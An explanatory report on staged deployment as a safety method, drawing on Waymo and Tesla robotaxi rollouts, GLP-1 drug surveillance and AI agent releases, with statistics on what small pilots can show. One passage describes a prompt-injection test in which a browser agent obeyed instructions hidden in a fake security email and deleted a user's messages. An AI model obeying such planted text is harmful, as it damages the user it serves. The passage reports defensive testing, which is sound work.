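# Staged geographic deployment as a safety strategy for autonomous agents

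## What staged deployment is and what it is for

Staged deployment means releasing a new system to one city, one group of users or one kind of task at a time, with a decision before each new step. The aim is to keep early harm small and to learn enough at each step to decide on the next. Two industries have developed methods for this. Driverless taxi operators open one city after another, and drug and vaccine makers run increasingly large trials before approval, then watch for harm in ordinary use.

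In July 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, announced that its cars would soon drive in San Diego with no one behind the wheel, at first for employees only. Fox Business' *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) reports that the first public riders took rides on 1 September. Six weeks later, the company opened the service to anyone with its app, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

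The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the diabetes drug Ozempic (semaglutide) in December 2017. Almost nine years later, it ordered a new warning for Ozempic and all other GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. According to the FDA's *MedWatch Alert* (2026), these drugs may raise the risk of non-arteritic anterior ischemic optic neuropathy (NAION), a rare condition that causes sudden, painless and sometimes permanent vision loss in one eye.

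### The terms

An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with little step-by-step supervision. It might issue refunds, change database records or set up a new employee's accounts. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes any AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, even a game-playing program. The narrower definition is more useful here because it picks out the systems that can do damage during ordinary office work.

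*Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur. The usual unit for cars is the mile, and for drugs it is the dose, the patient or the person-year (one person taking the drug for one year). The natural unit for agents is the task. These units are crude. A mile on an empty road counts the same as a mile past a school, and a task that reads a file counts the same as one that pays an invoice.

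A *stage* is a period of deployment with fixed limits on place, users, permissions or volume. Waymo's deployment in San Diego had at least three stages, open first to employees only, then to a growing group of invited riders, then to everyone. A *gate* is the decision point between two stages, with its written criteria. Public authorities control some gates. Aere (2026), in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch*, reported that the company had received final approval to start service in San Diego that August. The company controls other gates. Waymo has published the acceptance criteria for the safety review that comes before its cars go onto public roads. But its announcements that Dallas and Houston were open to everyone give the number of riders served so far and no crash rate for either city, so an outsider cannot tell from them what record would have prevented the opening.

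A *baseline* is the rate of harm expected without the new system, against which its record is compared. A poorly chosen baseline can raise a false alarm or hide real harm. *In Brief* (2026), a note in the drug bulletin The Medical Letter, puts the incidence of NAION in adults over 50 at 2.3 to 10.2 cases per 100,000 person-years. An FDA study found a rate of 30 to 32 among adults with type 2 diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug. *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026), in Pharmacy Times, reports that the same study also found high rates among patients who had started two other kinds of diabetes drug, with 31 for SGLT-2 inhibitors and 26 for DPP-4 inhibitors. Diabetes is itself a risk factor for NAION, so it probably explains most of the gap between patients on GLP-1 drugs and the general population. The estimated risk with GLP-1 drugs was 1.43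 times the risk with DPP-4 inhibitors and 1.19 times the risk with SGLT-2 inhibitors, though chance could explain the second difference.

A *signal* is information suggesting a new or increased harm that deserves investigation but does not yet prove cause. Investigations of two signals involving GLP-1 drugs reached opposite conclusions. One signal concerned NAION, an eye condition. The Danish Medicines Agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect* dates the first reports in Danish semaglutide patients to the summer of 2024. By the end of May 2025, the agency had received 28 reports. Two studies of Danish health registers also suggested a link, and the agency pressed the European Medicines Agency (EMA) for a review. EMA's *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (2025) reports that semaglutide roughly doubles the risk in adults with type 2 diabetes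 and that the condition may affect up to 1 in 10,000 people who take the drug.

The other signal concerned suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Reports from patients on GLP-1 drugs led the FDA to open an investigation in July 2023. Its review included a comparison of 2,243,138 people who had newly started either a GLP-1 drug or an SGLT-2 inhibitor. It found no increased risk, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA finds no increased suicide risk with GLP-1 medications*, and the agency asked manufacturers to remove the warnings about suicidal thoughts that were on some labels. An observer who had only the first reports could hardly have told the two signals apart.

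### The phases of drug testing and the harms they miss

Drug developers test new drugs in phases, each with more people than the last. In phase I, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so researchers can find a tolerable dose. Phase II tests the drug in up to several hundred patients with the disease to see whether it seems to work and which side effects appear early. Phase III enrols several hundred to several thousand patients. Researchers usually assign them at random to the new drug or to a comparison, such as a placebo or an existing treatment, and the results provide most of the evidence the regulator uses to decide whether to approve the drug.

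Approval is the gate at the end of phase III, after which the number of users can go from thousands to millions. Surveillance, sometimes called phase IV, then begins. Companies and regulators collect reports of suspected harm from patients and clinicians, and researchers search health records for patterns. The findings may lead to a changed label, as with semaglutide, or lead the maker to withdraw the product, as happened in 1999 with the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield.

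The FDA's summary of Ozempic's trials, *OZEMPIC* (2018), reports 4,087 patients in seven trials (though its breakdown by sex adds up to 4,807) and another 3,297 in an eighth, which followed people at high risk of heart attack and stroke for two years. The serious side effects it lists are low blood sugar, inflammation of the pancreas, complications of diabetic eye disease and allergic reactions; it does not list NAION.

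The main trials of semaglutide were too small to reliably detect a side effect as rare as NAION. Product information held by the Philippine FDA lists 4,107 patients on the drug across the six main phase III trials, most of which lasted 30 or 56 weeks. Even if every patient had taken it for two years, the total would be about 8,200 person-years. EMA estimates one additional case of NAION per 10,000 person-years of treatment, so the trials would have produced 0.8 extra cases on average, and fewer over their actual durations. A single case would have looked like chance, because NAION also occurs in people who take no drug.

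Even pooled trials can yield too few cases for a firm comparison. Because single GLP-1 trials had few or no cases, the FDA combined 126 of them, covering 134,253 patients and 288,879 person-years. Pharmacy Times reports 15 probable cases, 10 in patients on GLP-1 drugs and 5 in patients on placebo. The rates were 6.4 per 100,000 person-years with the drugs and 3.8 without. Three more cases in the placebo group would have raised its rate to about 6.1, nearly the same as the rate with the drugs. The FDA still describes the risk as "potential".

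Even a large early stage can mislead if it differs from the stage that follows. A 30-week drug trial cannot reveal a harm that takes two years to develop, and trials tend to leave out the frailest patients, who take the drug later.

### Operating conditions and the safety driver

Drug trials control who takes the product and how much, but a driverless car also needs limits on the conditions it drives in. Its *operational design domain* is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds, places) that its makers designed the driving system to handle. Snow is an obvious boundary. Before going to Denver, Waymo prepared its software with training runs in the Sierra Nevada, Michigan and New York, Quartz (2026) reported. Freeways are another boundary. When Waymo opened Dallas to all riders in August 2026, it had not yet begun driverless testing on the city's freeways. It called that testing the final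 step before offering freeway routes to the public.

The service area is a separate limit from the domain, and often a tighter one. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) notes that the new services pick up and drop off riders only in certain parts of San Diego, Tampa and Denver. A car may be able to drive on streets where the company does not yet sell rides. The domain matters more when judging evidence, because a million miles driven in dry weather are poor evidence of how a car will drive in snow.

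Companies usually begin with a safety driver, a person behind the wheel who watches the road and can take over. Waymo, which calls this person an "autonomous specialist", returned its software to this stage when it adopted a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. In July 2026, it was still driving the IONIQ 5 with a specialist present, while its existing vehicles were about to go driverless in four new cities.

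When an autonomous car has a safety driver, a software mistake usually leads to a takeover rather than a crash, so the crash record reflects the performance of the driver and the software together. To assess the software alone, engineers must judge what would have happened without each takeover. Only driving without a safety driver directly measures the system's own crash rate, but it is also more dangerous. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers uses only its driverless miles.

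A user who approves each of an AI agent's actions before it takes effect is a close counterpart to the safety driver. Reid and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy, meaning how far its designers intend it to run without user involvement, as one factor in its risk. If a clerk must approve every payment an agent proposes, a low rate of bad payments is partly due to the clerk's checks, so it is weak evidence of what the agent would do once the clerk stops checking.

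### Three purposes, which can conflict

The simplest reason to stage a release is to limit harm while the developer knows least about how the agent will behave. Expected harm is the rate of harm multiplied by exposure. Before launch nobody knows the rate well, but the developer can set the exposure. If an agent fails badly in one task out of a hundred, a first stage of 1,000 tasks would produce about ten bad failures, while a release to a million tasks would produce about ten thousand. Capping the number of tasks limits harm as long as the damage from each failure is bounded. It gives much less protection against an agent that can erase a company's shared records in a single task.

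Staging also produces evidence, but only if the stage has enough exposure for the harm to appear, it resembles the next stage, and someone counts the incidents. Reid and colleagues recommend "staged testing that gradually increases exposure" to possible harm, combined with simulations, comparison against baselines and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail). They also point out that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together, which is a reason to distrust a clean early record. In one of their examples, a personnel agent that processes new hires has to coordinate with other agents that grant computer access and set up payroll. A pilot confined to the personnel department could run for months without testing those handovers, where errors can pass from one agent to the next.

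The remaining purpose, and the easiest to forget, is to allow comparison with places the system has not yet reached. If road injuries in San Diego fall in the year after driverless taxis launch there, but fall just as much in a similar city without them, the cause is probably something else, such as milder weather or new speed cameras. This comparison is no longer possible once every city has the service. Drug approvals usually rule it out from the first day because they open a whole national market at once. With no untreated region to study, the FDA had to compare people on GLP-1 drugs with people on other drugs, and the answer on NAION depended on which other drug it chose.

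A rollout can serve one of these purposes well and fail another completely. For example, a pilot of 100,000 driverless miles in one city is too short to show whether the cars have fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. Waymo calculates that in 270 million miles, to the end of June 2026, its cars had 841 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent. Those figures imply about 1,026 crashes for human drivers, or 3.8 per million miles, and about 185 for Waymo, or 0.7 per million. The pilot would therefore average about 0.4 injury crashes at the human rate and 0.07 at Waymo's, and the most likely count at either rate is zero. Even a system twice as dangerous as a human driver would average only 0.8 and could easily complete the pilot without an injury crash.

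Such a pilot limits harm very well and leaves every other city untouched for comparison. It will also expose common faults, such as cars that stall at junctions or stop in the wrong place for passengers, but it provides almost no information about injuries. Releasing the same system everywhere at once reveals rare crashes quickly, but the public bears all of the harm and no city remains for comparison. Putting ten cars in every city keeps exposure low but also leaves no city for comparison.

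In San Diego, Waymo opened its service to everyone six weeks after the first public rides. The company may have learned a good deal about local streets and everyday faults in that time. But its evidence on serious crashes came very largely from elsewhere, as its published safety analysis then covered five other metropolitan areas. The value of that evidence for San Diego depends on how similar the cities are.

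Developers of AI agents would like to borrow from both older practices, and they have few methods of their own. Reid and colleagues describe the governance of multi-agent systems as a young field with no established standards. But the harm a car or a drug can do is physically confined. A taxi in San Diego cannot hit anyone in Tampa, and a dose acts on the person who takes it. An agent available only to customers in one country can still send messages, alter files or move money in another, so limiting where its users live may do little to limit where its mistakes cause harm. Developers therefore need to work out which of the older methods depend on physical confinement and which would work just as well for software.

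## Choosing the units and order of expansion

On 21 May 2026, Waymo suspended freeway rides in every US city it served and paused its whole service in Atlanta. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) gives flooding and safety fixes as the reasons. Waymo could do both because it controls access by road type and by city separately. A developer planning a staged release has to decide early which controls to build, because it can only widen or narrow the release using controls it has already built.

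### What to expand along

The main units of expansion are place, users, permissions, task type, volume and software version. For an AI agent, place usually means the country of the customer's account. Access might go first to the developer's own staff, then to paying subscribers, then to everyone. Permissions determine what the agent may do without asking, such as reading a mailbox, drafting a reply or sending it. Task type distinguishes booking a restaurant table from moving money between bank accounts. Volume is the number of tasks, which can be capped for each user or in total. Version matters because an update can change an agent's behaviour for every user on the same day. Software companies guard against that with a *canary release*, which directs a small share of traffic to the new version before the rest.

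Limits on volume, permissions, users and places protect against different things. A cap on volume reduces only the number of failures. Withholding a permission removes a class of failure, since an agent that cannot delete files will not delete the wrong ones, however many people use it. Restricting users or places mainly determines who bears the harm and who is around to notice it. If an agent's worst mistakes could be severe, its developer should decide which permissions to grant before setting the other limits.

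Waymo has expanded along several of these lines. It started accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds in Phoenix, gave a few Nashville teenagers early access, and in September 2026 opened the accounts across 50 square miles of Nashville. It also introduced its new Ojai van in steps. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) reported in May that selected riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix would get it first. Washenko's *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (2026) reported that every rider in those cities could use it by August. Waymo already ran driverless cars in all three cities, so if a new fault appeared there, engineers would suspect the van first, rather than the streets.

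In Dallas, Waymo did the reverse and took an older vehicle, the Jaguar I-Pace, to a new city. In Denver it changed both the vehicle and the city at once, using Ojai vans to carry employees from about July 2026. If those vans brake oddly, engineers have to work out whether the cause is the vehicle or the city. It helps them that Ojai vans had already carried the public elsewhere for several weeks. Changing one thing at a time is slower, but it makes a bad result much easier to explain.

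### How Waymo opens a city

Waymo starts with a few cars and a person in the driver's seat. In January 2025 it began a tour of more than ten cities, starting with Las Vegas and San Diego and sending about ten vehicles to each city, according to Engadget's *Waymo to test its driverless system in ten new cities in 2025* (2025). The tour reached San Antonio that May and also included Houston, according to CultureMap San Antonio. In Denver, where testing began in September 2025, the cars collected three-dimensional data on the city's streets, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

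In *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), Waymo says it uses this driving to compare the software's performance with a baseline and to look for local peculiarities. It then adjusts the software where needed and tests again on the road and in simulation. Waymo adds that the peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", but it gives no count.

Driverless rides for employees come next. Wessling (2025) reported in *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities* that Waymo was removing its safety drivers in Miami on 18 November 2025 and would do the same in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando within weeks. Employees are convenient first passengers because the company can easily reach them and they have some idea of what to report. But this stage protects only the people inside the car, because pedestrians and other motorists encounter driverless vehicles from its first day.

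Members of the public then join by invitation. Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando reached this stage on 24 February 2026, and Waymo promised in *Ready to Ride* (2026) to add riders "on a rolling basis". Axios' *Waymo launches driverless car service in Dallas* (2026) listed Downtown, Deep Ellum and Bishop Arts among the districts the Dallas service first covered. Invitations let Waymo control how many people can call a car. Even so, nearly 150,000 people in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston had ridden before Waymo dropped the invitations.

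| City | Waymo announces driverless rides for employees | First invited riders | Open to everyone | Length of invited stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 18 November 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 23 weeks |
| Houston | 18 November 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 25 weeks |
| San Antonio | 18 November 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 33 weeks |
| San Diego | 8 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 6 weeks |
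| Tampa | 8 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 6 weeks |

The invited stage lasted about six months or more in Texas and six weeks in San Diego and Tampa. Waymo may have needed less time because it had learned from the earlier cities, or it may have hurried because it was trying to reach a million rides a week by the end of 2026. The dates fit both explanations, and an outsider cannot choose between them without crash rates for these cities.

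The service area within a city also grows. A Waymo spokesman told The Colorado Sun that the company opens in about 50 square miles, usually most of downtown and the surrounding neighbourhoods, and then expands. The Phoenix service area has reached 350 square miles. Denver's was 60 square miles when Waymo invited its first public riders there on 1 September, according to Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026).

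Freeways usually come late in an expansion, and service in Dallas opened to everyone without them. In the Bay Area, employees and their guests rode on freeways for more than a year before Waymo offered selected public trips there in November 2025, according to KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Waymo stopped freeway trips six months later because several cars had driven on sections closed for construction. It resumed them on 29 July 2026, at first only in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

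Airport service also requires someone else's consent. Denver's airport told The Colorado Sun that Waymo would need to get a permit and register as a commercial operator. In San Antonio, airport rides and open access began on the same day, so the order of these last steps can vary.

Safety, law and commerce all shape this sequence, to degrees that differ by city. Colorado has allowed driverless cars statewide since 2017, so Waymo drew Denver's boundary itself. The company says it must meet internal safety and ride-quality targets before it opens a city. But it also sells a $29.99-a-month subscription, Waymo Premier, that includes early access in new cities. Because people can pay to ride sooner, the first riders are not a random sample of the city.

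### How Tesla's order differs

Tesla began with a small pilot in Austin in June 2025. Rides with no safety monitor in the car reached Dallas and Houston in April 2026, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). Miami, Orlando and Tampa followed in July (EVwire, 2026). By 19 November, Tesla was also serving Fort Worth and San Antonio. According to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*, Tesla started using the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin in September and had just added it in Dallas, where its Model Y taxis were already running.

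Waymo usually starts in the centre of a city. Tesla's first areas in Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, by contrast, were quieter neighbourhoods outside the centre, according to The Standard's *Tesla's once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026).

Law explains much of Tesla's choice of states. Kothari attributes its concentration in Texas and Florida to lighter regulation, and notes that its Bay Area cars still carry supervising drivers because of California's rules. In July 2026, Tesla's executives gave analysts two reasons for expanding city by city. Lars Moravy, who runs vehicle engineering, said that regulation differs from one city to the next. Vaibhav Taneja, the chief financial officer, said the company wanted to sort out software and operating problems with a small fleet before deploying widely. Tesla has expanded this way even though Elon Musk had described its technology a year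 earlier as a general solution that would work anywhere.

Tesla has also widened its area without adding many cars. *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the company had 34 cars to cover its enlarged Houston area in October. Widening the map this way exposes the software to new streets but adds few miles on each. It can reveal a badly marked junction that confuses every car, but it provides very little evidence about crash rates. Asked about fleet size, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that a few vehicles can cover a lot of miles. Su Yang (2026), in the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology, put Tesla's total driverless distance at nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) by the end of September. Waymo had driven 270 million miles by the end of June.

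### How developers have staged AI agents

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on the user's behalf, on 23 January 2025. At first it was available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, who paid $200 a month. OpenAI also limited its permissions and tasks. Operator asked for approval before steps such as placing an order, handed control back to the user for passwords and card details, and refused some tasks, including bank transfers.

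The national limit probably did little to reduce exposure, because the United States is a very large market. The price reduced it much more and, as with Waymo's subscription, also led to an unusual group of users, here people who use AI heavily and quickly notice when it goes wrong. A month later, OpenAI extended Operator to Pro subscribers in Britain, Canada, Japan and many other countries, but not in the European Union.

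When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, Operator's more capable successor, in July 2025, it again delayed access in one region. The agent was not available at first in Switzerland or the European Economic Area (EEA, the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). OpenAI said only that it was still working on access there. The most likely reason is legal, because the excluded area follows a legal border. A mistake such as buying the wrong train ticket does about as much damage in Dublin as in Belfast, yet Operator had been released in Belfast and not in Dublin. Elsewhere, OpenAI limited usage directly, giving Pro subscribers 400 requests a month and those on cheaper plans 40.

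Anthropic used the number of users as its unit of expansion for Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets its Claude model click, type and fill in forms. The pilot began in August 2025 with 1,000 subscribers to the company's Max plan and had no apparent geographic criterion. Anthropic's stated concern was *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In one of the company's tests, the agent followed instructions in an email disguised as a security notice and deleted the user's messages without asking.

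Before the pilot began, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without the new defences and 11.2 per cent with them. The defences included permissions for each website, confirmation before risky actions such as purchases, and a block on whole categories of site, like financial services.

The 11.2 per cent is the share of attacks that succeed, so the number of successful attacks depends on how often users encounter them. If each of the 1,000 users ran 100 tasks a month and one task in 10,000 involved a hostile page, the pilot would see ten attacks a month and about one success. At the same rates, a million users would see about 1,120 successes a month. The real number could be higher, because criminals have much more reason to write attacks for a product with a million users than for one with 1,000. Anthropic opened the extension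 to all Max subscribers that November and to its other paid plans in December.

Developers can also expand by operating system. OpenAI released its Atlas browser worldwide in October 2025, but only for Mac computers, and limited its agent mode to paying customers. The reasons for that order were probably more technical and commercial than safety-related, since an agent's mistake with a bank account would harm a Mac user as much as anyone else.

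The clearest case of staging deployment for safety was by organisation rather than by geography. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, citing a leap in its ability to hack software. Under Project Glasswing, those organisations used the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. The order of access was itself a safety measure because it gave defenders a head start over attackers.

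On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had moved from limiting who could use the most capable model to limiting what people could do with it. This meant relying on software to recognise dangerous requests rather than on choosing trustworthy organisations. That approach is harder to verify, but it is the only option once anyone can sign up.

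### What a country boundary does for software

In these releases, developers used national borders mostly for reasons other than safety. Borders can still help with safety in a few ways.

Language is one basis for choosing which countries to open first. If a developer starts with countries whose main language its staff read, they can understand complaints and check what the agent wrote. They also avoid relying on safety filters tested mainly in English to work in other languages. Country is only a rough guide to language, since millions of people in the United States work in Spanish. Limiting the agent's working language would be more exact.

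A stronger reason is that a launch in one country falls under one set of rules on privacy, consumer rights and liability, so lawyers can settle who pays for a mistake before it happens. Driverless taxi companies need to do the same. Waymo is working with the insurer Allianz Partners on insurance and claims for Europe as it prepares to open in London and Munich. With a launch in a single country, injured users can also go to a regulator that has the power to demand records or order a halt. The regulator is more useful if it understands the product, so a developer could reasonably launch first in a country where it does.

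If an agent spends money, its developer could launch first in countries where payments are easiest to reverse. Customers can usually dispute a card payment, but an instant bank transfer is much harder to recover, so whether a mistaken purchase becomes a permanent loss may depend on a country's usual payment method. Alternatively, the developer could forbid the agent to use transfers.

A border does not confine what an agent does, nor does it create a separate environment as a new city does for a self-driving car. Users in Canada and Australia visit many of the same websites and run the same version of the agent, so a defect in that version affects both countries on the same day. A hostile web page can also reach users in either country. The geographic limit is also imperfect, because travellers take their accounts abroad and other people disguise their location.

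For workplace agents, a single customer organisation is often a better unit of expansion than a geographic area. It has its own files and accounts, an administrator who can switch the agent off, and records of how often staff made the same mistakes before they had the agent. A developer could learn more by expanding from ten firms to a hundred than from one country to five. The agent could still email outsiders, so its permissions would need limits too.

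### Easy places or representative ones

After choosing its units, a developer must decide which places or tasks to open first. *Easy-first* ordering starts where the system is least likely to fail, as Tesla did in quiet neighbourhoods. *Representative-first* ordering starts with conditions that resemble the eventual market, including the difficult ones.

Starting with easy cases limits harm while the failure rate is still unknown. It also exposes basic faults with less disruption, since a car that stalls in an empty suburb blocks fewer people than one that stalls downtown. But a record built on easy cases may make the system look much better than it is.

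Suppose an agent fails badly once in 100,000 easy tasks and ten times in 100,000 hard ones, and that hard tasks will make up 30 per cent of its eventual work. Its overall rate will be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10, or 3.7 failures per 100,000 tasks. A pilot of easy tasks will give an estimate of about 1, less than a third of the true rate. Running the pilot for longer will only make the developer more certain of the wrong number. On average, a representative pilot of 100,000 tasks would give the right rate, but the agent would fail 3.7 times instead of once.

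A developer can also include a larger share of hard tasks than the eventual market will contain. In a pilot split equally between the two kinds, 100,000 tasks would produce 5.5 failures on average. The developer could then estimate the failure rate for each kind and combine the rates in the proportions it expects later. This pilot does the most harm of the three, but it gives the most information about the tasks that cause most of the failures. It makes sense only where each failure is small or reversible.

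Waymo has partly avoided the choice by varying supervision along with difficulty. Nick Rose, a product manager for its expansion, said in 2025 that the company wanted test cities "that are going to challenge our system". Las Vegas offered dense traffic and chaotic drop-off zones at hotels and casinos. San Diego was closer to Phoenix, where Waymo already ran a service, and Waymo used it to check that the software could manage without much earlier driving in the city. In both cities, the cars had a person at the wheel who could prevent most of the harm that a hard city might otherwise cause. Waymo opened its San Diego service to the public in September 2026, but did not include Las Vegas in that month's launches or October's. It has not said why, and the reason may have nothing to do with traffic.

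This approach suits AI agents better than cars, because engineers do not have to guess what the agent was about to do. When a clerk rejects a payment, the log shows the amount and recipient that the agent proposed. A developer can therefore test an agent on difficult invoices from the first day, have a clerk approve or reject each payment, and count the bad proposals without suffering their effects. The count is less reliable for long tasks, because each correction changes what the agent sees next. It also excludes any mistakes that the clerk does not catch.

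For most agents, it is sensible to try hard cases early under close supervision and to start unsupervised work with easy ones. Before a wide release, the developer should run an unsupervised stage with a representative mix of tasks and users, small enough that the failures are tolerable. If the developer skips that stage, the agent will first handle hard cases unsupervised in the full release.

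## Calculating what a small exposure can show

A stage small enough to keep failures tolerable will often end with no serious failures. The developer then has to decide how much evidence of safety that record provides. The calculation is short, and the best time to do it is before the stage begins, when the developer can still make the stage bigger.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose an agent completes n tasks, and each task has the same small probability p of a serious failure, whatever happened in the others. The expected number of failures is λ = np. The number that actually occur then closely follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. The probability of exactly k failures is

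P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

and the probability of none is e^(−λ). A clean record becomes less likely as the true rate rises. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set e^(−λ) equal to 0.05. The solution is λ = 2.996, or about 3, and dividing by n gives a rate of 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: if n exposures produce no events, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n.

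Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits one of its examples. Radiologists had long used a contrast agent that caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on a new agent described 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8 per cent, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. If the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one, a group of 167 patients would have 0.25 reactions on average, and 78 per cent of such groups would have none.

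The bound means that a clean record would occur only one time in twenty if the true rate were as high as 3/n, not that the rate has a 95 per cent probability of being lower. The approximation is good, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 operations. Statistical software may print a somewhat higher limit, about 3.7/n, because the usual two-sided 95 per cent interval gives 97.5 per cent confidence when there are no events, as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains.

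A pilot in which an agent handles 1,000 tasks without a serious failure is still consistent with a serious failure rate of 3 in 1,000. At that rate, an agent that handles a million tasks a month after release would have 3,000 serious failures each month.

The same method works when a few failures have occurred. For k failures, we find the λ at which k or fewer would occur only 5 per cent of the time.

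| Failures seen in n tasks | 95% upper bound on the rate | Tasks needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 77,500 |

One failure raises the number of tasks needed from 30,000 to 47,400. The developer should set the permitted number of failures in advance, or else use a test designed for repeated checking, rather than plan for 30,000 clean tasks and extend the test after a failure. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) warns against such extensions in road tests because they give an unsafe system extra chances to pass.

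### The chance of noticing a harm

The rule of three also shows how large a trial must be to detect a rare harm. In a trial of 3,000 people, a harm that affects one person in 10,000 will produce 0.3 cases on average. The probability of seeing at least one case is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26 per cent, so about three in four such trials would record no cases. A trial needs 30,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one case.

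A single case of harm is rarely enough to implicate a new product, because most harms also occur without it. The developer has to show that the harm has become more common. A test's *power* is the probability that it will detect a given increase in the rate of harm.

Suppose a stage would average ten events at the baseline rate. If the rate has not changed, chance will produce 16 or more events about 5 per cent of the time, so 16 is a reasonable alarm threshold. If the rate has doubled, the stage will average 20 events and reach the threshold 84 per cent of the time. That probability is the test's power, and it falls to 79 per cent if the baseline average is nine. A stage therefore needs about ten expected events at the baseline rate to detect a doubling with the customary 80 per cent power.

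That figure assumes an exactly known baseline. Waymo comes close to having one, because people drive billions of miles in the cities it serves. In an example with 71 million of its own miles, Waymo found that human data beyond about 100 million miles barely narrowed the uncertainty. In a drug trial with a placebo group of equal size, researchers have to estimate both rates from the trial itself, so they need about 18 expected events in the placebo group to reach the same power.

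The rarer an event is, the more exposure it takes to expect ten of them. Human drivers on the streets Waymo uses have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or ten in about 2.7 million miles. They have 0.21 crashes with a serious or fatal injury per million miles, or ten in about 48 million. Waymo's fleet, which by June 2026 was covering more than 4 million miles a week, would drive the first distance in less than a week and the second in about twelve weeks. If clerks send one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account, a developer needs about 100,000 payments to find out whether an agent does so twice as often.

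Large increases are much easier to find. When the baseline predicts half an event, three events are enough for an alarm, and a tenfold increase will produce at least three 88 per cent of the time. In the payments example, a pilot of this size is 5,000 payments. So a small pilot can catch a system that is many times worse than the one it replaces, though it will usually miss one that is only twice as bad.

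### Waymo's record, city by city

Waymo publishes crash rates for five areas where it has driven enough to make comparisons. Its benchmarks are human crash rates adjusted for the parts of each city where its cars drive. Multiplying the benchmark by Waymo's miles gives the number of crashes human drivers would have had. The table applies the Poisson distribution to Waymo's figures through June 2026. "Serious" means someone suffered an incapacitating or fatal injury.

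| Area | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Serious crashes Waymo had | Probability of so few by chance | Reduction in all injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 15% | 87% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 3% | 84% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0 | under 0.01% | 65% |
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.2 | 1 | 0.1% | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 32.1 | 2 | under 0.01% | 90% |
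| All five | 271.3 | 57 | 3 | under 0.01% | 82% |

The evidence for Waymo's reported 100 per cent reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta is weak. Cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had no serious crashes there 15 per cent of the time. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.35 serious crashes per million miles, more than one and a half times the human rate of 0.22. The evidence on crashes causing any injury is much stronger, because human drivers would have had about 55 of them in Atlanta and Waymo had about seven.

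A single crash can change what a record this small shows. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* describes a collision in Atlanta in October 2026. A speeding car struck an SUV and then hit a Waymo that had stopped to yield to it, and two people in the speeding car reported serious injuries. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so it will include this one if the police report confirms the severity. If the crash had happened before the end of June, the probability of seeing so few serious crashes by chance would have been 43 per cent instead of 15 per cent.

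Austin's 3 per cent is below the usual 5 per cent threshold, but when five cities are examined, the chance that at least one would produce a result this unusual by luck alone is about 14 per cent. Combining cities gives stronger evidence. At human rates, Austin and Atlanta together would be expected to have had about 5.5 serious crashes, and the probability of none is 0.4 per cent.

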